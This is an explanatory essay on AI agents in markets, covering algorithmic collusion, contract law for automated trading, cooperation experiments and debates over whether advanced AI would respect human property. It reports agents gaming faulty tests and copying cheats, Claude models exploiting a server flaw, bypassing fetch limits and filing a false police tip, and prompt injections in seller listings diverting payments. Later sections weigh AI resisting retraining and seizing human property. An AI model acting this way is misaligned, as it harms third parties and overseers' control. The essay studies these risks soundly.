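Competition authorities usually look for an explicit agreement between firms. According to Goldstein, financial regulators also rely on evidence of communication or intent, because the prevailing view is that people would struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. An investigator of Fish and colleagues' sellers would find no messages between them, only an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents' written reasoning would not be conclusive, because a model's account of its reasons may not describe what caused its decision, as Brunnermeier explains.

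Market manipulation raises a similar problem. The planning speculators in Dou's simulations created bubbles without communicating or sharing an intent. Brunnermeier adds that if many small traders tacitly coordinate, each may be too small for a regulator to identify as the manipulator.

Existing law works better when people have helped the algorithms coordinate. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, targeted the use of competitors' private data in pricing algorithms. The department could object to the data sharing without having to show that the software had any intent.

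Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling what Dou, Goldstein and Ji found "collusion". Brown argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. Many economists instead define collusion as a system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices above the competitive level. By that definition, the price triggers count as collusion but the learning errors do not, even though both affect the market similarly.

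There are also good reasons not to punish firms just because their prices are high. Petrol stations all raise their prices when oil becomes more expensive, and no court would want to treat that as an offence. A law based on results would require courts to estimate what the competitive price would have been. Fish and colleagues could calculate it because they wrote the demand formula themselves, but nobody has such a formula for a real market.

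## Will AI agents keep agreements and uphold rules?

Honest traders often keep their promises because they would lose more later by breaking them than they would gain at first. Colluding sellers keep their prices high for the same reason. A supplier that delivers shoddy goods saves money today but loses the customer's later orders. On small sales, the risk of losing those orders matters more than the threat of a lawsuit, which would cost more than the goods are worth.

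### Keeping faith without a court

Suppose two firms trade every month, and each can deliver what it promised or cheat. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single month each firm does better by cheating. Now suppose that each firm delivers until the other cheats, and cheats in every month after that. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. A firm that always delivers gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later month. Delivering is at least as good when

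3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat of losing future trade deters an AI agent from cheating only if the agent will still be trading under the same identity next month. If the probability of that is *r*, the condition for keeping promises becomes δ*r* ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.9, *r* must be at least about 56%. If owners replace half their agents every month, δ*r* is 0.45 and cheating is more profitable.

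The damage is greater if agents can escape a bad record by changing their names, which would also undermine a shared ledger. If strangers trust every new name, an agent that cheats and then changes its name collects 5 every month instead of the 3 it would get by being honest, so honesty isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that people can still cooperate if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. In the example, suppose newcomers get only 1 a month for their first two months. An agent that cheats gains 2 at once but then loses 2 in each of the two months after it starts again as a newcomer. With δ at 0.9, those losses are worth 3.42 today, so cheating leaves the agent worse off. But every honest newcomer also loses 3.8 of the 30 it would otherwise have earned.

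Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes and can change their names for free, no equilibrium produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers are distrusted until they build a good record. Marketplaces could charge an entry fee instead, but that would shut out people who expect to earn little. They could also give each person one free identifier that they can't replace, and a register of AI agents might do the same for software.

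A company can also keep an agent's name but switch it to a new model, in which case the agent's past record reflects the old model's behavior. But copies of one model behave more alike than two people do, so traders could judge a new agent by the record of other copies if they had a way to verify which model it runs on and what instructions it has.

### The person behind the agent

A customer who loses money to a disposable agent may still be able to sue whoever deployed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds the people who used them, even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated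 system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed to attribute them differently. Neither text treats the software as a party to the contract, so neither depends on whether AI systems ever gain legal rights.

These rules solve much of the problem of disposable identities, because a company that deletes an agent still owes the debts the agent ran up. But they help only if the other side can find out who used the agent and has a claim large enough to be worth pursuing. They also do little against a shell company without assets, which its owners can abandon almost as easily as a username.

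The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* concerned trades made by software at about 250 times the market price, which no buyer would knowingly have paid. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading firm B2C2 traded through an unsupervised program. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with very few orders. Its software wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little security for their loans, and bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf at whatever price it could get. B2C2's programmer had set the firm's program to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to work out a price. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

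Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its own terms. A Singapore court held in 2019 that this was a breach of contract, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 by four judges to one. Quoine had argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 must have known that the other side was mistaken. A program does not know anything in the legal sense, so the majority looked at what its programmer had known. The programmer had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in a thin market and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who saw them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

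After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges cancelled thousands of trades under rules that already allowed it. Quoine had promised not to cancel trades. Both decisions supported traders' expectation that the terms they agreed to will hold, even when one side's software malfunctions.

The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because somebody chose the rules, but it fits an LLM agent poorly because often nobody has chosen the price it offers. UNCITRAL's model law suggests a different test, under which a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, this. But when both sides use agents and nobody reads the messages, a court still has to decide whose knowledge counts.

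### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to get LLM agents to cooperate. It used four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, including a prisoner's dilemma. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

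In games played only once, the newer models almost always cheated. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. The researchers then added one of these arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same agents met again with a probability of 80% after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the monthly trade above, cooperation can pay once this probability reaches 50%.
- **Reputation.** Agents changed partners every round but could see a partner's recent record. In one version they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
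- **Mediation.** Agents could let a mediator act for them according to a published plan. For example, the mediator might deliver for both firms if both delegate, but cheat on behalf of its client if only one does.
- **Contracts.** Agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

A contract can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose the two firms agree that a firm that cheats must pay 3 to a partner that delivers. If the partner delivers, cheating now yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from delivering. If the partner cheats, delivering yields 3 in compensation and cheating yields 1, so each firm does better by delivering whatever its partner does.

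The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is what they would get if everyone cheated and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
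| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not measured |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | not measured |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, selfish agents can sustain full cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium under each, so the large differences reflect which equilibrium the agents reached. Competition helped cooperation when one of these arrangements was in place, because models that cheated earned less and became less common. Without one, competition eliminated the cooperative models.

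The weak results for reputation matter most for commerce, where agents will often deal with strangers. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If agents did this in a real market, they would reward anyone who replaced an old name with a new one, instead of making newcomers earn good treatment. The finding may exaggerate the problem, because partners without a record appeared at the start of the game, before anyone had been let down.

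Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the points that full cooperation would have yielded, while Claude earned 56%. The payments could only move points between players, so an agent could do well by getting others to sign terms that favoured it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. In these cases agents kept their agreements, and some profited at the others' expense.

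A program enforced every contract, just as one enforced the commitments that stabilised Fu and colleagues' simulated banks. The high scores therefore show that LLM agents can write and accept sensible agreements, but not that they would keep agreements they could break. The setups that used repetition and reputation had no enforcement, so they come closer to testing whether agents keep their agreements. Most match-ups ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

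### Buyers that take the first offer

An agent can keep every agreement it makes and still serve its principal badly by agreeing too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one, aiming to get everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

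Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60–100% of cases. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. GPT-4.1, the least biased model in this test, took the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. By contrast, the leading models showed little preference for the business listed first in search results.

This makes it less likely that buyers' agents will break up tacit collusion. In the lamp market, a buyer's agent that accepts an $8 offer because it arrived first will never see a rival's cheaper one. Sellers would then compete to reply first, much as trading firms race to act on stale quotes.

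More choice also made customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. Newer models have since replaced these and may compare more offers before accepting one. A marketplace could also collect offers for a minute and show them to buyers' agents together, as in a batch auction.

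Some businesses in the simulation invented awards, claimed that rivals had poisoned customers, or hid false instructions to the buyer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. If such tricks worked often, honest businesses would lose customers to dishonest ones, and people would have good reason to stop letting agents sign contracts for them.

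### Cheating that spreads

A contract covers only what its parties thought to write down. Much of business also depends on people following rules when nobody is checking, even though others may be getting away with breaking them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 LLM agents to test whether they do the same.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer to pass the test.

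When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated.

In later rounds, team members could read one another's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table gives results from a separate experiment, in which Vaid varied how many accepted cheats agents could see.

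| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. This suggests that training can prevent cheating, but it does not show which company's models are more reliable. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

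Most agents followed the record of accepted work instead of their instructions. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, Luna agents' copying of the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, so permission cannot fully explain the copying. Besides setting a precedent, the record showed them how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw one then cheated. Catching a cheat may therefore do little good if the record still shows everyone how it worked.

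Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But cheating spread as a way to solve one problem and did not become a lasting convention. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

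About 80% of the agents ran on Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a fault in it. Agents might be less willing to copy one that bills for work it has not done, because that takes money from a customer, whereas gaming a broken test harms nobody directly. Still, companies already keep shared records of what their automated systems accept, and an agent that processes expense claims could learn from those records which false claims succeed.

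### Breaches outside the laboratory

Agents also break rules without an example to copy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that nobody had asked for. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that the unpaid fee was for a state agency's database.

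*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A person with the same assignment would probably have realised that they shouldn't practise on a police tip line. The instructions did not mention police forms, so the agent had to recognise for itself a rule that most people take for granted.

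Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so nobody can use it to compare Claude with human employees. Still, the cases show that an agent may treat a fee or an access restriction as an obstacle to its task instead of a rule to respect.

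### Who objects to a breach?

A rule survives occasional breaches if other people object to them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model of law without a state, for example, buyers boycott a dishonest seller. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute applies this model to AI agents. It argues that getting ordinary participants to punish breaches is harder than getting them to comply, because people will mostly comply once they can predict which acts others will punish. Punishment here includes criticism and exclusion as well as fines.

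The essay calls for AI agents with normative competence, an idea from the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. Such an agent can notice social disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it, and change what it does next. It does not need a complete list of rules in advance, which would soon go out of date as courts issued rulings and customs changed. The essay also calls for agents to help enforce rules. If agents replaced many of the buyers who would have boycotted dishonest sellers, and the agents kept buying, those sellers would have less to fear even if every agent was honest.

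Vaid's agents showed some of this competence. When a record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid arranged the warnings, so these results show that agents can respond to objections but not whether they will raise them unprompted.

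Agents have more trouble noticing disapproval when it comes late. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was nearly 12 weeks after Claude sent it, and the task had long since ended. The agent had no chance to learn from the complaint, although people could change later models or their instructions in response.

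A few experiments have tested whether LLMs will punish a breach at their own expense. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a game in which one player divides $30 with another and a third party can pay to punish an unfair split. Over 60 trials, several of the five models tested punished at rates close to people's. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar game in which models also reported their emotions, and concluded that emotion influenced their choices more than cost did. A model's report of anger may not show what caused its decision, but both studies suggest that LLMs can recognise a textbook case of unfairness and act on it.

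They did worse in a game where they had to identify who was contributing too little. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could then pay to punish one another. Most models punished the members who had contributed more, and only the model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish those who had contributed little. Allowing punishment lowered contributions slightly, whereas it helped to sustain them in the human experiment that the study copied. Revenge does not explain the misdirected punishment, because agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round.

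An LLM in a game also punishes with points it can't spend elsewhere, while a commercial agent would be punishing with its principal's money. Suppose a shop's agent refuses to buy from the cheapest supplier because that supplier cheated another shop. The first shop pays more, and most of the benefit goes to its competitors. A principal who wants the lowest price would tell the agent to buy anyway. Individuals may be more willing than businesses to pay for punishment. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people do not object when an LLM acting for someone enforces fairness in response to another player's offer.

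Agents could make some kinds of enforcement easier. A shop's agent could check a supplier's record before every order, report a late delivery within seconds, and switch to an equally cheap rival with a better record. The agent could then penalize a bad supplier without sacrificing anything, provided it could trust the records. But when the dishonest supplier is also the cheapest, avoiding it would still cost the shop money.

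### Do models inherit human norms?

LLMs learn from human writing, in which people make promises, complain about broken ones and explain why cheating is wrong, so we might expect them to follow human norms even when nobody enforces them. LLMs have punished unfair splits, and GPT-4o often cooperated in one-off games even though it had nothing to gain by cooperating. Both findings support this expectation.

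The newer models in the same games almost never cooperated, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned fairness or social norms. They presumably learned from much of the same human writing as the older models, but later training, or a greater ability to follow the instruction to maximise points, may have outweighed it. With that instruction, the games are a harsh test, showing how the models behave when a principal asks for selfishness, not how they behave by default. But many companies will tell their agents to do something similar, such as maximise profit, and a norm that disappears under that instruction gives the agents' trading partners little protection.

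Human writing also records that people often break a rule when they see others break it. Vaid notes that language models reproduce this conformity, and argues that it is why a cheat spreads once it is accepted. An agent could therefore inherit both the belief that cheating is wrong and the habit of doing what others get away with. Which prevails would depend on the conduct it sees. As long as most of an agent's trading partners are people who keep their promises, conformity should help keep it honest. If agents come to deal mainly with other agents, they will increasingly copy one another, and a breach that one system accepts could spread to many others before any person objects.

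## Would highly capable AI systems respect human property?

If the norms that AI agents learn from human writing prove weak, property will need some other protection. In the hardest case, AI systems follow only their own interests. Whether they would still leave people's land, savings and companies alone depends partly on how evenly matched the two sides are, as a simple model of ownership shows.

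### Ownership as a convention

The British biologist John Maynard Smith used the hawk-dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without fighting. Two players want the same prize, and each can act as a hawk, which fights if necessary, or a dove, which backs down. In the standard version, described in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, two doves each have an even chance of getting it, and two hawks fight until one wins and the other is injured. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4, the average payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

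| | Second player is a hawk | Second player is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is a hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **First player is a dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

When two hawks meet, each averages −1 because it is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4. Whichever type is rarer does better, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and everyone averages 0.5.

Players can do better if they can see who had the prize first. Suppose they all follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are not", which *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* calls the bourgeois strategy, and each is the owner half the time. Owners get 2 and intruders get 0, so the average is 1 and nobody gets hurt. Neither of the simpler strategies does as well against this rule:

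- **A hawk** gets 2 as an owner but averages −1 as an intruder, because the owner fights back. Its overall average is 0.5.
- **A dove** has only an even chance of keeping the prize as an owner, which is worth 1, and gets 0 as an intruder. Its overall average is also 0.5.

The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners yield, is equally stable in this game. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* notes that paradoxical conventions of this kind can arise in Maynard Smith's work on owners and intruders. Everyone's average payoff would again be 1, but a field would change hands whenever a stranger walked into it, so nobody would plant one. Respect for owners is therefore a convention, since another rule could have settled the same disputes. In a population split between the two rules, the tipping point is 50%.

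### When one side always wins

The owner rule holds because an intruder risks as much in a fight as the owner does. With these payoffs, an intruder should attack once it expects to win more than two-thirds of its fights. An intruder that wins every fight without injury gains 2 by taking the prize and nothing by respecting the owner. The owner would lose 4 by resisting, so it should give way.

AI systems that could easily overpower people would be in the intruder's position, and they would gain by taking property unless third parties responded. If third parties had a 10% chance of responding, their response would have to impose a loss of more than 20 to make taking a prize worth 2 unprofitable.

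Owners can sometimes protect their property by becoming known for fighting back. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a passer-by who can take an owner's property or respect it, and who can first check the owner's reputation in exchange for a slightly lower payoff. Fighting leaves both sides worse off than if the owner gives way, so the owner's only reason to fight is to deter future passers-by. Respect for property often spread when passers-by could see only the owner's last response, but it collapsed when they could see how often each owner had fought.

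More information about owners' reputations did harm because owners learned to fight just often enough to deter thieves. Once they all fought equally often, checking reputations was no longer worth the expense, so passers-by stopped. Owners then had no reason to fight, and theft became safe. AI systems could search years of records about every owner, so they might weaken this kind of deterrence. A reputation for resistance would also fail to deter an intruder that resistance cannot hurt.

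### Sharing a law with machines

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people should care more about sharing a law with robots than about sharing values. He reasoned that someone who had to move abroad would choose a country for its useful work, cheap goods and low theft rather than its people's answers to a values survey. A retiree would worry less about work but would still need neighbours who respected property. Hanson thinks people will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. Their savings could buy a comfortable life, if not a central one, provided robots deal with people under the same law they use among themselves.

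The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar comparison in the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*. Patel estimates that about a fifth of a well-paid American's income goes to old people. Workers pay because moving abroad or becoming an outlaw would be worse, not out of love for pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. An AI system would need some other reason to keep human owners under the same law as itself.

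In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would have a reason to respect human property if they could earn wages and own property themselves, because they would have something to lose. If a group of them seized everything that people owned, other AI systems could not be sure that their own property was safe, and would have less reason to work or invest. The group would then find less to buy, even if nobody touched its own property. Assadi also argues that secure property is a focal point, and that leaving it is dangerous because nobody can be sure where everyone else will settle instead. This could restrain AI systems even if they did not like people or need their work.

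In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Assadi that AI systems could agree to protect every owner who still did useful work and rob the rest, including idle human shareholders. Assadi answered that today's best AI system will also be obsolete one day. It will then depend on its savings, as people do, so it has reason to oppose a rule that only the useful may own things.

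The most capable systems might never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they would still hold back from stealing if they relied on weaker systems, which might refuse to work or demand higher wages after seeing people robbed. Filan replied that strong AI systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers first. Whether that threat would work depends on how well the stronger systems could protect the computers.

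Assadi does not propose giving rights to the models of early 2026, which in his view lacked consistent goals. He adds that rights would encourage companies to build trustworthy AI systems, because a company could recover its costs only from a system willing to hand over some of its wages. Filan points out that a company that could make a system that loyal would have less need for property rights to keep people safe. Assadi accepts this for the first such systems but expects later systems' values to drift.

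### Trade as an alternative to war

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have rights, but they rely on trade with people to keep the peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it if its goals are not quite right, so a system that cared about its goals would have reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and AI as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. The table lists humanity's payoff first.

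| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would prefer peace. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. AI systems would gain from such a right only as much as people lost, and people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

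"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce, and in the paper's game-theoretic model it gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

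This total gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If δ is the weight each side gives the next exchange relative to the current one, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side would have to value next year's gains at more than 80% of this year's. With one a month, it would have to value them at more than 99%.

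The weight must also allow for the chance that trade will end, as with agents whose owners keep replacing them. Suppose an AI system trades daily and expects a 25% chance each year that its developer will replace it. With these illustrative payoffs, it would do better to attack, even if it cared about the future as much as the present.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when the two sides can trade, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The new rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace depends on what each side expects of the other. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%.

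Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support that claim, but the groups involved were far closer to each other in ability than people and advanced AI systems might be.

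The model covers AI systems of moderate power, which could lose a war against people. It also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems did every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

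A lawyer who could do her own accounts may still hire an accountant because her time is limited. If she could run a copy of herself to do the work in half an hour for $100, the accountant would have to charge less than that. AI systems can copy themselves wherever they have enough computing power. While computing power is scarce, they may have better uses for it than the jobs people can do. If it becomes cheap, people might still find work, but at wages too low to live on.

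### Could AI systems leave people out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI systems could have the benefits of secure property without respecting humans' property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first question whether there would be many AI systems to keep in order. One system might gain a large enough lead to control the world, or several might merge or build a single successor to pursue all their goals. In each case, the remaining system would not need anyone else's trust.

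Even if there were many AI systems, they could agree to respect only one another's property. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to view taking human property as farmers view a neighbour taking eggs from his hens. The farmers are not alarmed, because they know he would not take their eggs. AI systems might not have to guess at one another's intentions, because they might be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a new system that they all trusted. People could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

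Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the human residents would take over, even though nobody can say when or how. But weak owners can keep their property if others defend their claim to it. A two-year-old can own a house that any adult could seize, because other adults would object. Those adults were once children and often have children of their own, so the case that AI systems would respect human property requires them to have a comparable reason to object to its seizure.

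Hadfield and Weingast's model supports the same conclusion as the mouse city, because rules in the model need to benefit only those who help enforce them. If AI systems could enforce property rights among themselves, people's property would be safe only if excluding people from the system was difficult or dangerous.

### Why leaving people out might be difficult

Assadi doubts that AI systems will trust one another completely. Rational parties fail to reach bargains mainly because each has private information and neither can bind its future self, and greater intelligence does not remove these obstacles. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the systems that run on them, so a system might not be able to prove its honesty by sharing its network's contents. If the parties built an enforcer together, one of them could plant a hidden flaw in it. If AI systems still have to judge one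 another by past conduct, a record of robbing people would count against them.

Assadi also expects AI systems to join the economy gradually. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he foresees a long period in which people and AI systems work together under existing law. By the time human labour is obsolete, AI systems would have savings and contracts that depend on that law. One of his examples, that AI systems struggle to shop online, is out of date because agents now shop for people, but his argument requires only that some gaps in ability last long enough for AI systems to come to depend on the law.

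Assadi accepts that a sudden leap by one system would defeat the proposal. He puts the chance of explosive self-improvement by AI software at 5–10%, because the software would have to advance without the growing supplies of chips and data that helped it in the past. Someone who thinks a leap is likely has much less reason to trust property as a safeguard.

Assadi's last reply is that "AI against humans" is only one way to divide the world, and that most possible divisions never lead to war. An investment firm run by people and AI systems might have more in common with a similar firm than its AI systems have with all other AI systems. But if the law treats every AI system as property and every person as a potential owner, it creates the division between AI and humans that he wants to avoid. He compares this to slavery, which gave slaves a common cause against free people.

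### What the disagreement comes down to

The two sides differ mainly over the size of three quantities. For AI systems that care only about their own interests, taking human property pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*.

*G* is what the takers gain minus what they lose in any fight, *p* is the chance that others see the seizure as a precedent that threatens them, and *L* is what the takers lose if property then becomes insecure.

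Suppose a coalition of AI systems owns assets worth 100, people own assets worth 10, and a fight would destroy 2 of those 10. The coalition would gain 8. If it would lose 40 from property becoming insecure, seizing people's assets is profitable only when *p*, the chance that doing so makes property insecure, is below 20%. If the coalition's assets grow to 1,000 and its possible loss to 400, while people still own 10, the threshold falls to 2%. People could therefore become safer as their share of the economy shrank, unless *p* fell faster than the threshold.

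| | Makes respect more likely | Makes taking more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from taking (*G*)** | People own little that AI systems need, can do costly damage in a fight, or still do useful work | People own scarce land or energy, and AI systems could win quickly and cheaply |
| **Chance of a precedent (*p*)** | Many kinds of AI system exist, each may become obsolete, and one law covers everyone | One system dominates, or AI systems can verify that a seizure will stop at people |
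| **Loss from insecurity (*L*)** | AI systems own a great deal and depend on one another's work and investment | AI systems own nothing, or the takers can supply all their own needs |

The sharpest disagreement is over *p*. Assadi thinks that each AI system will take the robbery of humans as a sign that it could be robbed too, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it will see the robbery as people see a farmer collecting eggs, with no bearing on the safety of its own property. No experiment has tested this, because no AI system yet owns property of its own. For the same reason, *L* is zero for today's systems, whatever the value of *p*. The companies and people who direct these systems do have property to lose, which protects other owners for as long as they remain in control.

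The inequality applies only to systems with no moral objection to theft. Assadi wants property rights as a safeguard in case that objection is missing or fades. On AXRP, Assadi guessed that giving AI systems property rights would perhaps halve the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar, leaving it at 5–10%.

### Alaska, conquest and animals

Assadi's favourite example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property not owned by the federal government. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, win any war that followed and divide the proceeds. He argues that they hold back mainly because seizing the property would make everyone else fear expropriation. But a person in Montana can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, so *p* is unusually high. Filan made much the same objection, adding that Alaskans would fight back and that people who produced nothing would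 be a different case. Assadi calls Alaska a hypothetical example and does not offer it as evidence.

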